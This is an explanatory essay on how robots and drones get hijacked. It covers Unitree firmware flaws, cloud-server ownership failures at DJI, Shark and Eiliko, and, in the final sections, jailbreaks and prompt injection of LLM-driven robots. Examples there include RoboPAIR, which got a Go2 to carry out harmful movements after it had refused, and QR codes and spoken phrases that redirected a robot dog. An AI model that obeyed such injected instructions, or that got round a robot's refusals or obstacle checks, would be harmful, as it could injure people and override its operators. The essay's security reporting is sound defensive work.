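The experiment falls short of a real attack. Kwon and colleagues built the tampering into their own control system and ran it from the start, so they didn't have to break in or begin altering data in both directions at the same instant. A person moved the Atlanta arm by hand, so no two runs were identical and the researchers couldn't confirm that the normal and altered data matched exactly. The mathematical part of the result is stronger, and it applies to any machine with the right symmetry.

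An independent camera would expose the mirroring because its picture doesn't depend on the altered reports. It would show the robot on the right when the reported position was on the left. The camera needs its own connection because an intruder who controls the only link might also flip the video, although any visible writing would then appear backwards.

*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for false position reports from a factory arm. Software estimates the arm's joint angles from an overhead camera that the arm's controller can't influence, and compares them with the angles the arm reports. The researchers tested the detector by replaying old, normal reports while the arm moved slightly differently. It raised the alarm earlier and more often than three other methods, most clearly when the arm's hand was less than a centimetre off.

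If a camera isn't practical, the robot can send an extra number calculated from its true position with an asymmetric formula. With the formula *y*² + *y*, a robot 2 metres to the right (*y* = −2) would send 2. The controller, working from a false position 2 metres to the left, would calculate 6. Ueda and Kwon use a more complicated formula so that an intruder can't correct the number with a fixed adjustment. An intruder who watches for long enough can still work out the formula, especially if the robot travels all over its area, so the formula has to change regularly.

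### The American drone that Iran put on display

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer told an interviewer that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it fly home on autopilot. According to the engineer, fake GPS signals then gave it a false position close to its base in Afghanistan, and it landed in Iran. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said only that operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over the country's west.

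Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to forge. Some experts have suggested that Iran could have got round this by jamming the military signals too, since the drone might then have fallen back on civilian ones if its designers had programmed it to. Nobody outside the American programme has been able to say whether they did.

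The aircraft's condition fits the engineer's story, since a drone that had fallen out of control from a great height would have been in pieces. But the autopilot could also have brought the drone down gently in the wrong place after a malfunction. The Texas test six months later doesn't settle the question, because it involved civilian signals and a hovering drone.

If the engineer was right, Iran hijacked the drone and then captured it, but if the drone malfunctioned, Iran captured a machine that nobody was controlling at the time. President Obama asked for the drone back, and Iran kept it. In 2013 Iranian television broadcast footage that it said came from the drone's memory, and in 2014 Iran unveiled what it called a copy. But nobody has shown that Iran ever flew the captured aircraft itself. Having the drone gave Iran its shape, its materials and perhaps some stored data, all of which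 can be useful even to someone who cannot command the aircraft.

### Reusing captured drones in Ukraine

A captured Russian Geran gives Ukraine information more than a usable weapon, because it is a one-way attack drone and dangerous to recover intact. *Ukraine finds Russia's Geran drones fitted with a compass* (Katola, 2026) reports that in October 2026 investigators found that newer Gerans carry a magnetometer, a magnetic compass that satellite jamming doesn't affect. The electronics were still Western, and Ukraine uses that evidence in its work on sanctions.

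A find like this helps against every drone of the same type, although it gives no control of any of them. It can also show the limits of the enemy's improvement. A compass gives direction but not position. If a drone had only a compass and the wind pushed it sideways at 10 kilometres an hour, it would be 5 kilometres off course after half an hour.

Small drones are easier to reuse. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine repair and fly enemy drones that have come down more or less intact. Many are made of commercial parts, so a workshop can replace the radio or flight software instead of defeating the drone's security. This gives the captor control of only that drone. Others in its unit remain under their own operators' control unless they share its keys. Sabouri notes that each Spot, a robot dog from the American company Boston Dynamics, has its own cryptographic keys, which limits the damage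 in the same way.

Some robots can be compromised without a workshop. According to a 2025 INCIBE advisory, the Vision 60's network sockets and USB port accepted any device without authentication, so an outsider who could touch the robot could get onto its internal network. A few minutes alone with it might be enough to attach a device that gave access later, after the owner had taken the robot back and believed it was safe.

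The usual measures against reuse make a drone worthless or dangerous to whoever finds it. Its makers can encrypt its memory, lock its flight software, or fit a charge that destroys the electronics. In April 2025, Russian social media accounts described captured Ukrainian drones with hostile software that damaged the USB port of a connected computer, blocked reprogramming, or revealed the new pilot's position. The claims are plausible, but they came from the side that was warning its own troops to be careful. Replacing the whole flight computer should remove such software, but it takes more work and parts for each drone.

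A reused drone also looks and sounds like the enemy's. This may get it past enemy lookouts, much as K-2SO's appearance gets him past Imperial guards, but it may also lead the new owner's side to shoot it down.

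## Control taken through a robot's own software

An intruder can take over some robots without physically capturing them, by gaining root access to the computer that runs their movement. The intruder can then change the robot's software, much as soldiers can replace a captured drone's flight software in a workshop, and can disable the official remote control.

The best-documented cases involve Unitree, a Chinese company that makes four-legged robots (the Go2 and B2) and humanoids (the G1 and H1). According to Activant Capital, an investment firm, Unitree has reportedly shipped more than 37,000 robots to factories, universities, police forces and homes.

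### Why root access outranks the remote control

A remote control sends requests, such as "walk forward slowly", to a walking program on the robot. Other software can also send requests, at more than one level. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Interface* (2026) describes a project in which software can set a G1's walking speed, position its arms or send it low-level commands.

The G1 robot's walking program is one of many programs on its movement computer. *Locomotion Control*, a set of project notes on the robot, explains that a debugging mode shuts this program down so that other software can command the motors directly. No program is then running to carry out a request to walk forward.

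An intruder with root access can deliberately stop a robot from obeying its remote. They could shut down the walking program and drive the motors themselves, or leave the program running but make it ignore the remote. Authenticating the remote's messages doesn't help, because the intruder can remove that check. An emergency stop that passes through the same computer can also fail, but a switch that cuts power to the motors would still work.

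Many of a robot's safety limits are also software. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes the security researcher Olivier Laflamme, who gained root access to a G1 robot. Laflamme says an intruder could tamper with the robot's perception and movement and disable its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

An attacker with root access can also block repairs. In 2018 the security company IOActive infected two SoftBank robots, NAO and Pepper, with experimental ransomware, software that disables a machine until its owner pays. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the program disabled the factory reset, the usual way to return a robot to its original software.

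The owner of a Unitree G1 may have less control over it than an intruder does. The project notes mention known security flaws as the way to get root access to the robot's movement computer. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," concluded Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

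### One key for every robot

Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers published three sets of flaws that let outsiders run their own programs on Unitree robots.

| Flaw | Models | Access needed | Missing check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Bluetooth range | A separate key for each robot, and a check on setup data | Unitree announced updates on 29 September 2025 |
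| Go2 message flaw, February 2026 | Go2 firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on EDU models | The robot's network | Authentication of the sender | No longer worked on the standard 1.1.11; EDU models will probably stay open |
| Go2 app flaw, February 2026 | Go2 firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 | The phone app's stored data | A check on what a program contains | Firmware 1.1.13, 24 February 2026 |
| UniBLEed chatbot flaw, August 2026 | G1 EDU | A cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi | A check on where uploaded files go | Firmware 1.5.5.0, 1 September 2026, not independently checked |
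| UniBLEed Bluetooth flaw, August 2026 | G1 EDU firmware up to 1.5.2 | Bluetooth range and Unitree's server | Pairing, and proof of ownership | Server fixed in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 as above |

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer installs on a device. EDU models are versions that buyers can program more freely.

UniPwn was a flaw in the way owners connect a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. The robot has no network yet, so it receives the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. Unitree encrypted these messages with the same key in every robot, so anyone who had the key could pose as the owner of any of them. The robot then passed these details to a program with root access without checking that they were only a name and a password, so an outsider could send a command in their place.

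Four Unitree models had the same weakness because they share firmware, according to NVD (2025), the US government's database of software flaws. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported it to Unitree in May 2025. Unitree stopped replying in July, and the researchers disclosed the flaw publicly on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future", but gave owners no date or version number.

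Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but that they ignored him. A robot on police duty is worrying because a stranger can easily get within Bluetooth range of it.

A fix also helps only the robots that receive it. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covers an investigation by Benn Jordan, who showed the same kind of weakness in a Unitree robot dog that executed commands sent as its Wi-Fi password.

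### Programs that anyone could supply

Owners of the Go2 robot can make their own routines by arranging ready-made blocks of actions in a phone app, and a component on the robot runs them. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways that Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, found to give this component a hostile program.

On firmware 1.1.7, the component accepted programs over the robot's internal message network without authenticating the sender, and ran them with root access. Unitree asked the pair to try again on version 1.1.11. The method no longer worked on the standard Go2, but the component was still vulnerable. The same day, the pair found that they could alter the action blocks the Android app had saved on the phone, and the robot would run whatever the app then sent.

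In the app attack, the program comes from the owner's app, so authentication would accept it and only a check of its contents would reveal the problem. The attack is harder to carry out than UniPwn because the intruder needs access to the app's data, not just to be near the robot.

In both demonstrations, the hostile program started when someone pressed a combination of buttons on the official handheld controller. The program stayed on the robot between uses, so the owner's controller could still start it long after the intruder had left.

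Unitree released a fix for the app flaw in firmware 1.1.13 and began stricter reviews of the programs that users upload to its online marketplace. The reviews matter because an owner might download a routine that a stranger had tampered with. Unitree will probably leave the message flaw in the EDU version, which Laflamme attributes to the needs of EDU buyers. Those needs presumably include sending their own programs to the robot. Letting each buyer set a password could keep strangers out without removing that ability, though it would cause some trouble in a classroom with many users.

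Another critical flaw in the Go2, affecting firmware 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, became public on 24 October 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates it 9.4 out of 10. An outsider can exploit it over a network without logging in, but only if the user unwittingly does something that helps. OffSeq knew of no attacks. Its AI-generated advice recommends version 1.1.11.5, but the entry's fixed-version field is blank, so owners should check with Unitree before relying on that version.

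### A server that gave out robots' secrets

Unitree gave each G1 EDU its own key, which is a better design than one key for all robots. The robot gives a nearby phone only an encrypted copy of its key. The phone app sends that copy to Unitree's server, which decrypts it and sends back the usable key.

Laflamme found two missing checks in this arrangement and published the findings on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. The robot gave the locked key to any Bluetooth device in range, without pairing. The server unlocked it for any Unitree account, without checking whether the account belonged to the robot's owner. With the key, a stranger could reach the robot's Wi-Fi setup, where a programming error allowed them to gain root access.

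VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) both describe the attack as needing no credentials. The robot itself requires none, but the demonstrated route needed a Unitree account, which anyone could open for free. VulnCheck rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 and classes the attack as complex.

The other UniBLEed flaw was in the G1's chatbot, which may also be open to spoken attacks. The chatbot accepted uploaded files without properly checking where they would be saved, so an outsider could put a program where another service would run it with root access. The attack required a connection through a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*).

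Unitree added the ownership check to its server in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. The check doesn't revoke keys the server had already issued. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the route still worked in late August for someone who already had a robot's key or an account linked to the robot. A borrower who had kept a copy of the key might still get in after returning the robot. The new firmware, 1.5.5.0, should close the remaining gaps, but Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Laflamme has not tested it.

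### Whether an infection could pass from robot to robot

Makris and Finisterre warned that UniPwn could become a worm that spreads between Unitree robots in Bluetooth range, but the demonstration they published only restarts a robot. GCVE (2025), another public database of flaws, lists a demonstration of UniPwn but no attacks, and rates UniPwn as not automatable. That rating comes from a brief assessment rather than an experiment, so the researchers' claim is disputed but not refuted.

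Laflamme had better evidence for UniBLEed because he tried the attack from one robot to another, using two G1s in one room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats his conclusion that the infection could continue from robot to robot indefinitely. He inferred this from a single step, since there was no third robot for the second to infect. He also didn't test the attack through walls or among robots with different firmware.

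A worm spreads widely only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. As a rough guide,

new infections per robot = robots in range × share still vulnerable × chance that an attack works

Suppose an infected G1 works in a warehouse with ten others in range. If half are vulnerable and four attacks in ten succeed, it infects 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 of them on average, and the outbreak grows until it runs short of targets. If the owner has updated eight of the ten, the average falls to 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the outbreak will probably die out. A robot kept in a flat with no others nearby infects nothing unless somebody brings it within range of another. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* likewise expects the spread of UniPwn to depend on how operators configure and update their robots.

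The two attacks also differ in what could stop them. UniPwn needed only the shared key, which an infected robot could carry, so it could have spread without an internet connection. Stopping it would have required action on every robot. Until updates arrived, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use a separate Wi-Fi network. In UniBLEed, the attacker had to get each new robot's key from Unitree's server, so the ownership check there blocked Laflamme's method against every G1 at once. None of these researchers reports a worm spreading outside a test.

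### What changed between 2017 and 2026

In 2017, IOActive researchers examined more than a dozen robots from companies including SoftBank, Universal Robots, UBTECH and Rethink Robotics. They found nearly 50 flaws and took over industrial robots designed to work beside people. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) summarises the findings as weak or missing authentication that let an attacker control robots, update their firmware or read their sensors.

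The company's April 2026 review describes 38 flaws in three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton worn to help with walking. Sixteen of the flaws were critical. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands over Bluetooth from any device within 70 metres. The window cleaner would install new firmware without checking that it came from the manufacturer. In 2017 IOActive had recommended authentication, encryption, secure default settings and a way to report flaws. According to the review, none of the three products had adopted any of these basic protections.

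Comparing the 2017 and 2026 studies shows that some companies still sell robots without protections that specialists were asking for nine years ago. It doesn't show that robots have become less secure, because the studies looked at different kinds of products and three robots are too few to represent a market. The researchers also used an AI tool in the 2026 study, which may have found flaws that people would have missed.

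IOActive thinks the biggest change is that breaking into a robot no longer takes specialist knowledge. This claim is convincing for a robot that accepts commands from anyone. It fits UniBLEed less well, because Laflamme, an experienced researcher, spent about three months on the G1 and had to combine several weaknesses.

Manufacturers' responses have been uneven. Of six companies that IOActive contacted in 2017, four replied. Two of them promised fixes that never came, and one flaw took more than a year to fix. In 2026 Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was not pursuing reports from outside researchers. IOActive concludes that the industry's relationship with researchers hasn't materially improved, but Unitree's has. Unitree stopped answering Makris in July 2025, but it opened an official channel for reporting flaws that November, and in August 2026 it paid Laflamme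 $5,000 for the two G1 flaws. Laflamme praised its security team but thought it needed more people.

### What a count of published flaws leaves out

About two thirds of the robot entries in the Robotic Hacking Community's database describe network attacks that need no login. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that half of the robot entries had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the AI software entries. Of the 1,134 entries the community assessed, which also cover drones and AI software, only 8 describe attacks that require touching the hardware. The community judged that 81 of the 255 robot entries could have serious effects on physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis, not a record of proven attacks.

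VicOne, a company that sells security for robots, helped build the database. CTFtime, a website about hacking contests, lists researchers from a VicOne laboratory as organisers of the group's Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". A security company benefits when robots look insecure. That is a reason to have other people check the classifications, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

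The number of confirmed fixes probably understates how many flaws manufacturers have dealt with. For example, Unitree has released firmware for UniBLEed that the flaw's discoverer hasn't tested. Even a confirmed fix doesn't protect a robot if its owner never installs it.

A weakness in a laboratory prototype can count as one entry, and so can UniPwn, which affects four commercial models. Price also affects the number of entries. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A more expensive robot with few entries may be safer, or fewer people may have been willing to buy one and take it apart.

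Even a real software flaw may not let an intruder do much in the physical world. *CPExploiter*, by Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues, reviewed research on network attacks against robotic vehicles, particularly drones, and found that 76.3% of the studies established a software weakness without testing whether it could cause a meaningful physical effect. Root access to a movement computer is a stronger result than most, but an intruder still needs working control software to make a humanoid walk somewhere useful without falling over.

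None of these figures measures actual attacks. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid when they wrote *SoK*, a review of humanoid security. This is weak reassurance, because an intruder with root access can delete the robot's logs, and an owner whose robot walks into a wall will probably report a fault rather than an attack. Calculating an attack rate would require investigated incidents from a known number of robots, and a database of flaws contains neither the incidents nor the number of robots.

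## Servers and credentials that command a whole fleet

Unitree's server unlocked a G1's key for any account holder without checking who owned the robot, but the attacker still had to get within Bluetooth range. Many home robots receive their routine commands through the maker's servers. If one of those servers also fails to check ownership, a stranger can command a robot in another country, and perhaps every other robot in the fleet.

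### How an order gets from a phone to a vacuum

People expect a robot vacuum's app to work when they are out, as The Verge observed in a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier on Security's *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026). A phone on a train usually can't connect straight to a vacuum at home, because the home router blocks connections that start outside. The order therefore takes a longer route:

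1. The vacuum connects to the maker's server and identifies itself with a credential, such as a digital certificate or a token. It keeps this connection open.
2. The owner taps "clean the kitchen" in the app, which logs in to the same server.
3. The server puts the order in a message channel that belongs to that vacuum.
4. The vacuum reads the order, starts cleaning and sends back its battery level, its map and sometimes its camera picture.

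Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the channel to a private inbox. The server should authenticate any person or device that tries to use an inbox, then check whether they are authorised to use that one. The first check alone establishes who is asking, but not whether the robot is theirs.

Suppose a fleet has *N* robots, each with a different owner. A correct permission list contains *N* pairs of owner and robot. If the server lets any genuine owner command any robot, it permits *N*² pairs. For 7,000 robots, that is 49 million pairs, and all but 7,000 of them let an owner command someone else's robot.

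Ordinary testing can easily miss this fault because every owner's robot works and the server rejects anyone without a credential. To find it, a tester has to log in as one owner and try to reach another owner's robot. An intruder can get a genuine credential by buying a robot.

The vacuum can't make up for the missing check. It trusts the maker's server, as the NS-5s trust VIKI in *I, Robot*, and usually can't tell which customer sent an order.

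### The Romo owner who reached 7,000 vacuums

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI, with a PlayStation controller. DroneXL (2026) describes how he used the AI coding tool Claude Code to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers, then built his own app. When he connected it, roughly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries responded. Fortune (2026) explains that he had extracted a security token meant to prove that he owned one vacuum, but the servers treated him as the owner of all of them.

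Azdoufal's token was genuine, but the server that relayed messages didn't limit which robots' messages the token could open, so he didn't have to steal a password or break into a server. He could access live cameras, microphones and floor plans. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* describes a test in which he used a serial number to find a Verge journalist's Romo. From another country, he saw that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80%, and he produced an accurate map of the house.

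He could also steer the vacuums. He said he had tested the remote control and the camera with a friend, according to The Verge's report, reprinted in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. So 7,000 is the number of vacuums that responded to his app, and he drove very few of them. Seeing a robot's data is different from controlling the robot, but the data may be what a burglar wants most, since a live picture and a floor plan can show whether anyone is at home.

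DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its staff found a "backend validation issue" during a routine review in late January. The issue affected the Romo and some of DJI's power stations, and two independent researchers reported it afterwards. DJI released patches on 8 and 10 February, but Malwarebytes reports that the company had called the problem fixed too early. Keller, writing for the retailer Digitec, says that the access ended on 11 February and that DJI had answered the report within 24 hours. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* noted at the time that some security problems remained.

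DJI may well have found the flaw first. If so, it knew for at least a week that strangers could look into its customers' homes. The researcher later collected a $30,000 reward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

### One Shark certificate for a whole region

The flaw in Shark vacuums, made by the American company SharkNinja, gave an intruder deeper control. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took a Shark vacuum apart and extracted the certificate it used to identify itself to the cloud service that SharkNinja rents from Amazon. SharkNinja's settings didn't restrict the certificate to the vacuum it came from, so tokay0 could use it to read other vacuums' messages and send them commands.

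A program on the vacuums then ran some of these commands with root access. Tom's Hardware reports that this exposed camera feeds, stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords, which the vacuums kept unencrypted. An intruder with the Wi-Fi password might then attack other devices in the house.

Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests products for the security company Finite State and called the vulnerability "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". He explained that three weaknesses combined: poor protection of the vacuum's electronics let someone extract the certificate, the cloud service accepted it for other vacuums, and those vacuums ran what they received. A team that tested only the vacuum or only the server could have rated each weakness as minor.

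The number of vacuums at risk is uncertain. Tokay0 monitored one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) gave a reply associated with the command feature. The certificate worked only within its own region, so the count excludes Shark vacuums in other regions.

Tokay0 took control of only one vacuum besides the one that supplied the certificate, and had bought both. The second was a different model, and CyberInsider (2026) reports that tokay0 could steer it. Tokay0 also watched through its camera. The test shows that the method worked across models, but not that it would have worked on all 673,816 vacuums. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) explains that tokay0 took the replies as evidence that those vacuums supported the feature, without testing them individually.

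CyberInsider also reports that another Shark vacuum, running older firmware, had stricter permissions. These would limit what someone could do with that vacuum's stolen certificate, but a single certificate with excessive permissions could still endanger vacuums whose own certificates were properly restricted.

Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. By tokay0's account, SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March, promised on 3 July to give a completion date by 10 July, and missed that deadline. The company also questioned whether the flaw deserved an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Tokay0 published the findings on 13 July but held back the attack code. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July and said that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against customers.

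### A companion robot with somebody else's words

Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a small robot toy that talks with its owner through a large language model. In October 2026, The Verge reported that Azdoufal, the Romo owner, could reach what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet of 68,000 robots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises the investigation. The exposed data included 13 million conversations, or about 190 per robot, and more than 31,000 profiles of children.

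The service had also analysed the conversations to describe its users. One profile recorded that a 52-year-old woman "currently feels isolated" and found it hard to trust her family. A swindler could use that information without accessing the robot. Photographs of children and short recordings were at public web addresses, where they could be opened without even logging in.

To test the access, a Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He altered the robot's stored memory and the way its language model responded. The robot then called the reporter Martha, claimed the reporter's parents had died in a car crash, and insisted the Earth was flat. When the reporter cited a teacher, the robot replied that the teacher was wrong.

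Talking is most of what a companion robot does, so Azdoufal had full control of it by determining what it said, although nobody sent a command to a motor. An owner might find false statements harder to spot than a vacuum driving into the hall at night, particularly if the owner is a child and the statements are less absurd.

Some of the altered robot's safeguards still worked, and it warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit and coercive orders. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change every robot in the fleet at once. The tests support this only in part, because they showed access to the whole fleet's data but changed the behaviour of only one robot, whose user had agreed to the experiment.

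Energize Lab would not answer questions about the findings. This matters more for a server fault than for a firmware fault, because owners have no version number to look up and so can't check for themselves whether a stranger can still reach their robot.

### One robot at a time or the whole fleet

CISA's *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025) covers home robots that an attacker could take over in some cases only from within Bluetooth range or with access to the network. Distance limits the damage from such a flaw. Suppose an intruder can visit five homes a day, while a second intruder spends 30 days extracting a credential and learning how to use it, after which it works on a whole fleet of 7,000. The number of robots each can reach depends on how long the maker takes to repair the flaw:

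| Days until the repair | Robots reached from nearby | Robots reached with a shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 31 | 155 | 7,000 |
| 141 | 705 | 7,000 |

The last row uses the time between tokay0's report to SharkNinja and the repair. The intruder who travels to each robot reaches 5 × *days* robots, and the one with the credential reaches all *N* once the preparation is over. For fleets of fewer than 150 robots, travelling is quicker. Visiting every robot in a fleet the size of the 673,816 vacuums that replied to tokay0 would take about 369 years.

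The risks also differ when the average harm is the same. Suppose each of the 7,000 robots has a 1% chance that an intruder will come near and take it over, independently of the others. The owners should expect about 70 hijacked robots, and more than 100 would be very unlikely. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that somebody will misuse a credential for the whole fleet. The average is still 70, but there is a 99% chance that no robots are hijacked and a 1% chance that all 7,000 are hijacked on the same day. A maker's support staff might cope with 70 calls for help spread over a year, but not with 7,000 at once.

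The number of robots a flaw affects doesn't show how much harm each one can do. A humanoid such as the G1 can injure somebody more easily than a vacuum can, so a Bluetooth flaw in a few hundred humanoids may be more dangerous than a server flaw in many thousands of vacuums. A jealous former partner who wants to watch one person doesn't need a fleet either. And a worm removes much of the protection that distance gives, because infected robots carry it within range of others.

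### Repairing every robot from one place

Central servers also make repairs much faster. SharkNinja's flaw was in its cloud settings, so the company could protect every vacuum by narrowing what the certificates allowed. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., owners had nothing to install. DJI fixed its flaw within weeks, and Unitree's ownership check was a similar repair.

A flaw in the robot's own firmware takes longer to remove. In January 2026, Ecovacs' *Security Announcement* (2026) described a fix for the Deebot X8 Pro Omni, a vacuum that did not properly check its Wi-Fi settings for hidden commands. Ecovacs had sent the update to all active users, but they still had to install it. In a fleet of 7,000, if half of the owners who had not yet installed an update did so each month, 875 robots would still be vulnerable after three months, including any that had been in storage the whole time.

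How soon a central repair happens depends on when the company decides to make it. SharkNinja took 141 days, and acted a week after tokay0 went public. It may have needed some of that time to check that stricter permissions wouldn't stop the vacuums from working. But the fix required no new hardware and no action by customers, so a delay of more than four months is hard to justify.

Other makers have handled criticism more openly. On 7 May 2026 Andreas Makris, one of the researchers who found UniPwn, reported serious flaws in the remote diagnostic and credential systems of Yarbo, a maker of garden robots. In a public letter, Yarbo's co-founder (2026) accepted that the core findings were accurate and admitted that the company's first response had not reflected how serious they were.

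Narrowing a server's permissions stops new commands from strangers, but it doesn't undo earlier ones. If an intruder had already copied a Wi-Fi password through a Shark vacuum, the password would still work until the owner changed it, and a malicious program installed on the vacuum might also remain.

Some buyers avoid the problem by choosing a vacuum that works offline. Tom's Hardware reports growing interest in designs that keep maps and camera pictures off the maker's servers. The owner of such a vacuum can't start it while away from home and may have to install security updates by hand. But a stranger who wants to take it over first has to get into the house, onto its network or within radio range.

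## Robots misled by words, images or tampered models

A robot that acts on whatever its microphone and camera pick up can be hijacked even when it is offline. If a large language model plans the robot's actions, a stranger may be able to redirect the robot by speaking to it or holding up a sign. Someone who supplied the model's training data may be able to redirect it with one prearranged word.

### Orders and observations in one input

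Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots*, describe a robot's planner as a function of two things:

plan = *G*(instruction, observations so far)

In an older robot, an order might be a button press and an observation a distance in centimetres, and the program handles them separately. A model that reads text and images mixes them. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as

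output = language model(encoded images, encoded text)

The two encoders turn pictures and words into numbers of the same kind, and the language model processes them together. A photograph of a printed word can therefore affect the plan much as the typed word would. Developers can train the model to give the operator's words priority, but the model only learns a tendency, which doesn't block other instructions the way authentication blocks unauthorized radio commands.

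Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. An outsider can try to mislead it in the same way, and the model may not produce a written plan that a defence could check.

Besides prompt injection, an outsider can use a jailbreak, a request worded so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. Owners who jailbreak their own robots misuse their authority but aren't hijacking them. A passer-by who takes control of a robot by either method is hijacking it, because they have no authority over it.

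### Requests the robot should have refused

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested the program RoboPAIR on three systems. RoboPAIR uses three language models. The first writes a request to the robot's model, the second scores how harmful the answer is, and the third checks whether the robot could carry it out. The first model uses the scores to improve its request, for up to ten rounds. The researchers chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each five times.

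| System | What the test produced | Direct request | Earlier chatbot method | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving model | Written plans for video clips, with no vehicle | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Actions on hardware | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with a GPT-3.5 assistant | Actions on hardware | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

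The earlier method did badly because it often produced stories, or commands that the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR's perfect score comes from 35 trials that covered only seven actions, and each trial allowed several attempts. For the Go2, the team prepared the requests on a computer and read them into Unitree's phone app, so they had a user's access to the robot, not a passer-by's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current one would comply.

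In another test, the researchers directly asked the Go2 to do something harmful and, after it refused, asked only for the movements involved. It complied in 34 of 35 trials, although the first request was still part of the conversation and showed what the movements were for. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the wording of the latest request than on what the robot would do. Walking forward is harmless on an empty floor but dangerous if somebody is in the way, so the wording alone can't show whether a movement is safe.

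The team also got the Go2's assistant to switch off obstacle avoidance. A designer can prevent this without improving the model's judgement, by not giving the planner access to that setting.

At the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively using only its ordinary camera and microphone. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team's firmware analysis again revealed a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. In one experiment, phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's context and changed how the dog behaved. In another, the dog read a printed QR code containing an instruction to run up to a certain person and jump.

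BT6 ran the dog with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, two Google models for robots. The results therefore apply to a Go2 with one of those planners and may not apply to the dog as Unitree sells it. Antipov doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

The team sorted the failures into three classes. An outsider's instruction may move the robot against its task or safety rules. Context the attacker created may replace the operator as the source of commands. Finally, earlier context may make the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's next commands. This is a lockout even though the operator's link and password still work. If the software is otherwise intact, clearing the model's context should end the lockout.

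BT6 also found ordinary software flaws in the Go2, including several that let an outsider run programs on it over a local network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. One risk was to the storage the dog uses for a factory reset. An intruder who reached that storage wouldn't need to manipulate the model, and the owner might not be able to undo the damage by resetting the dog.

### From one sentence to root access

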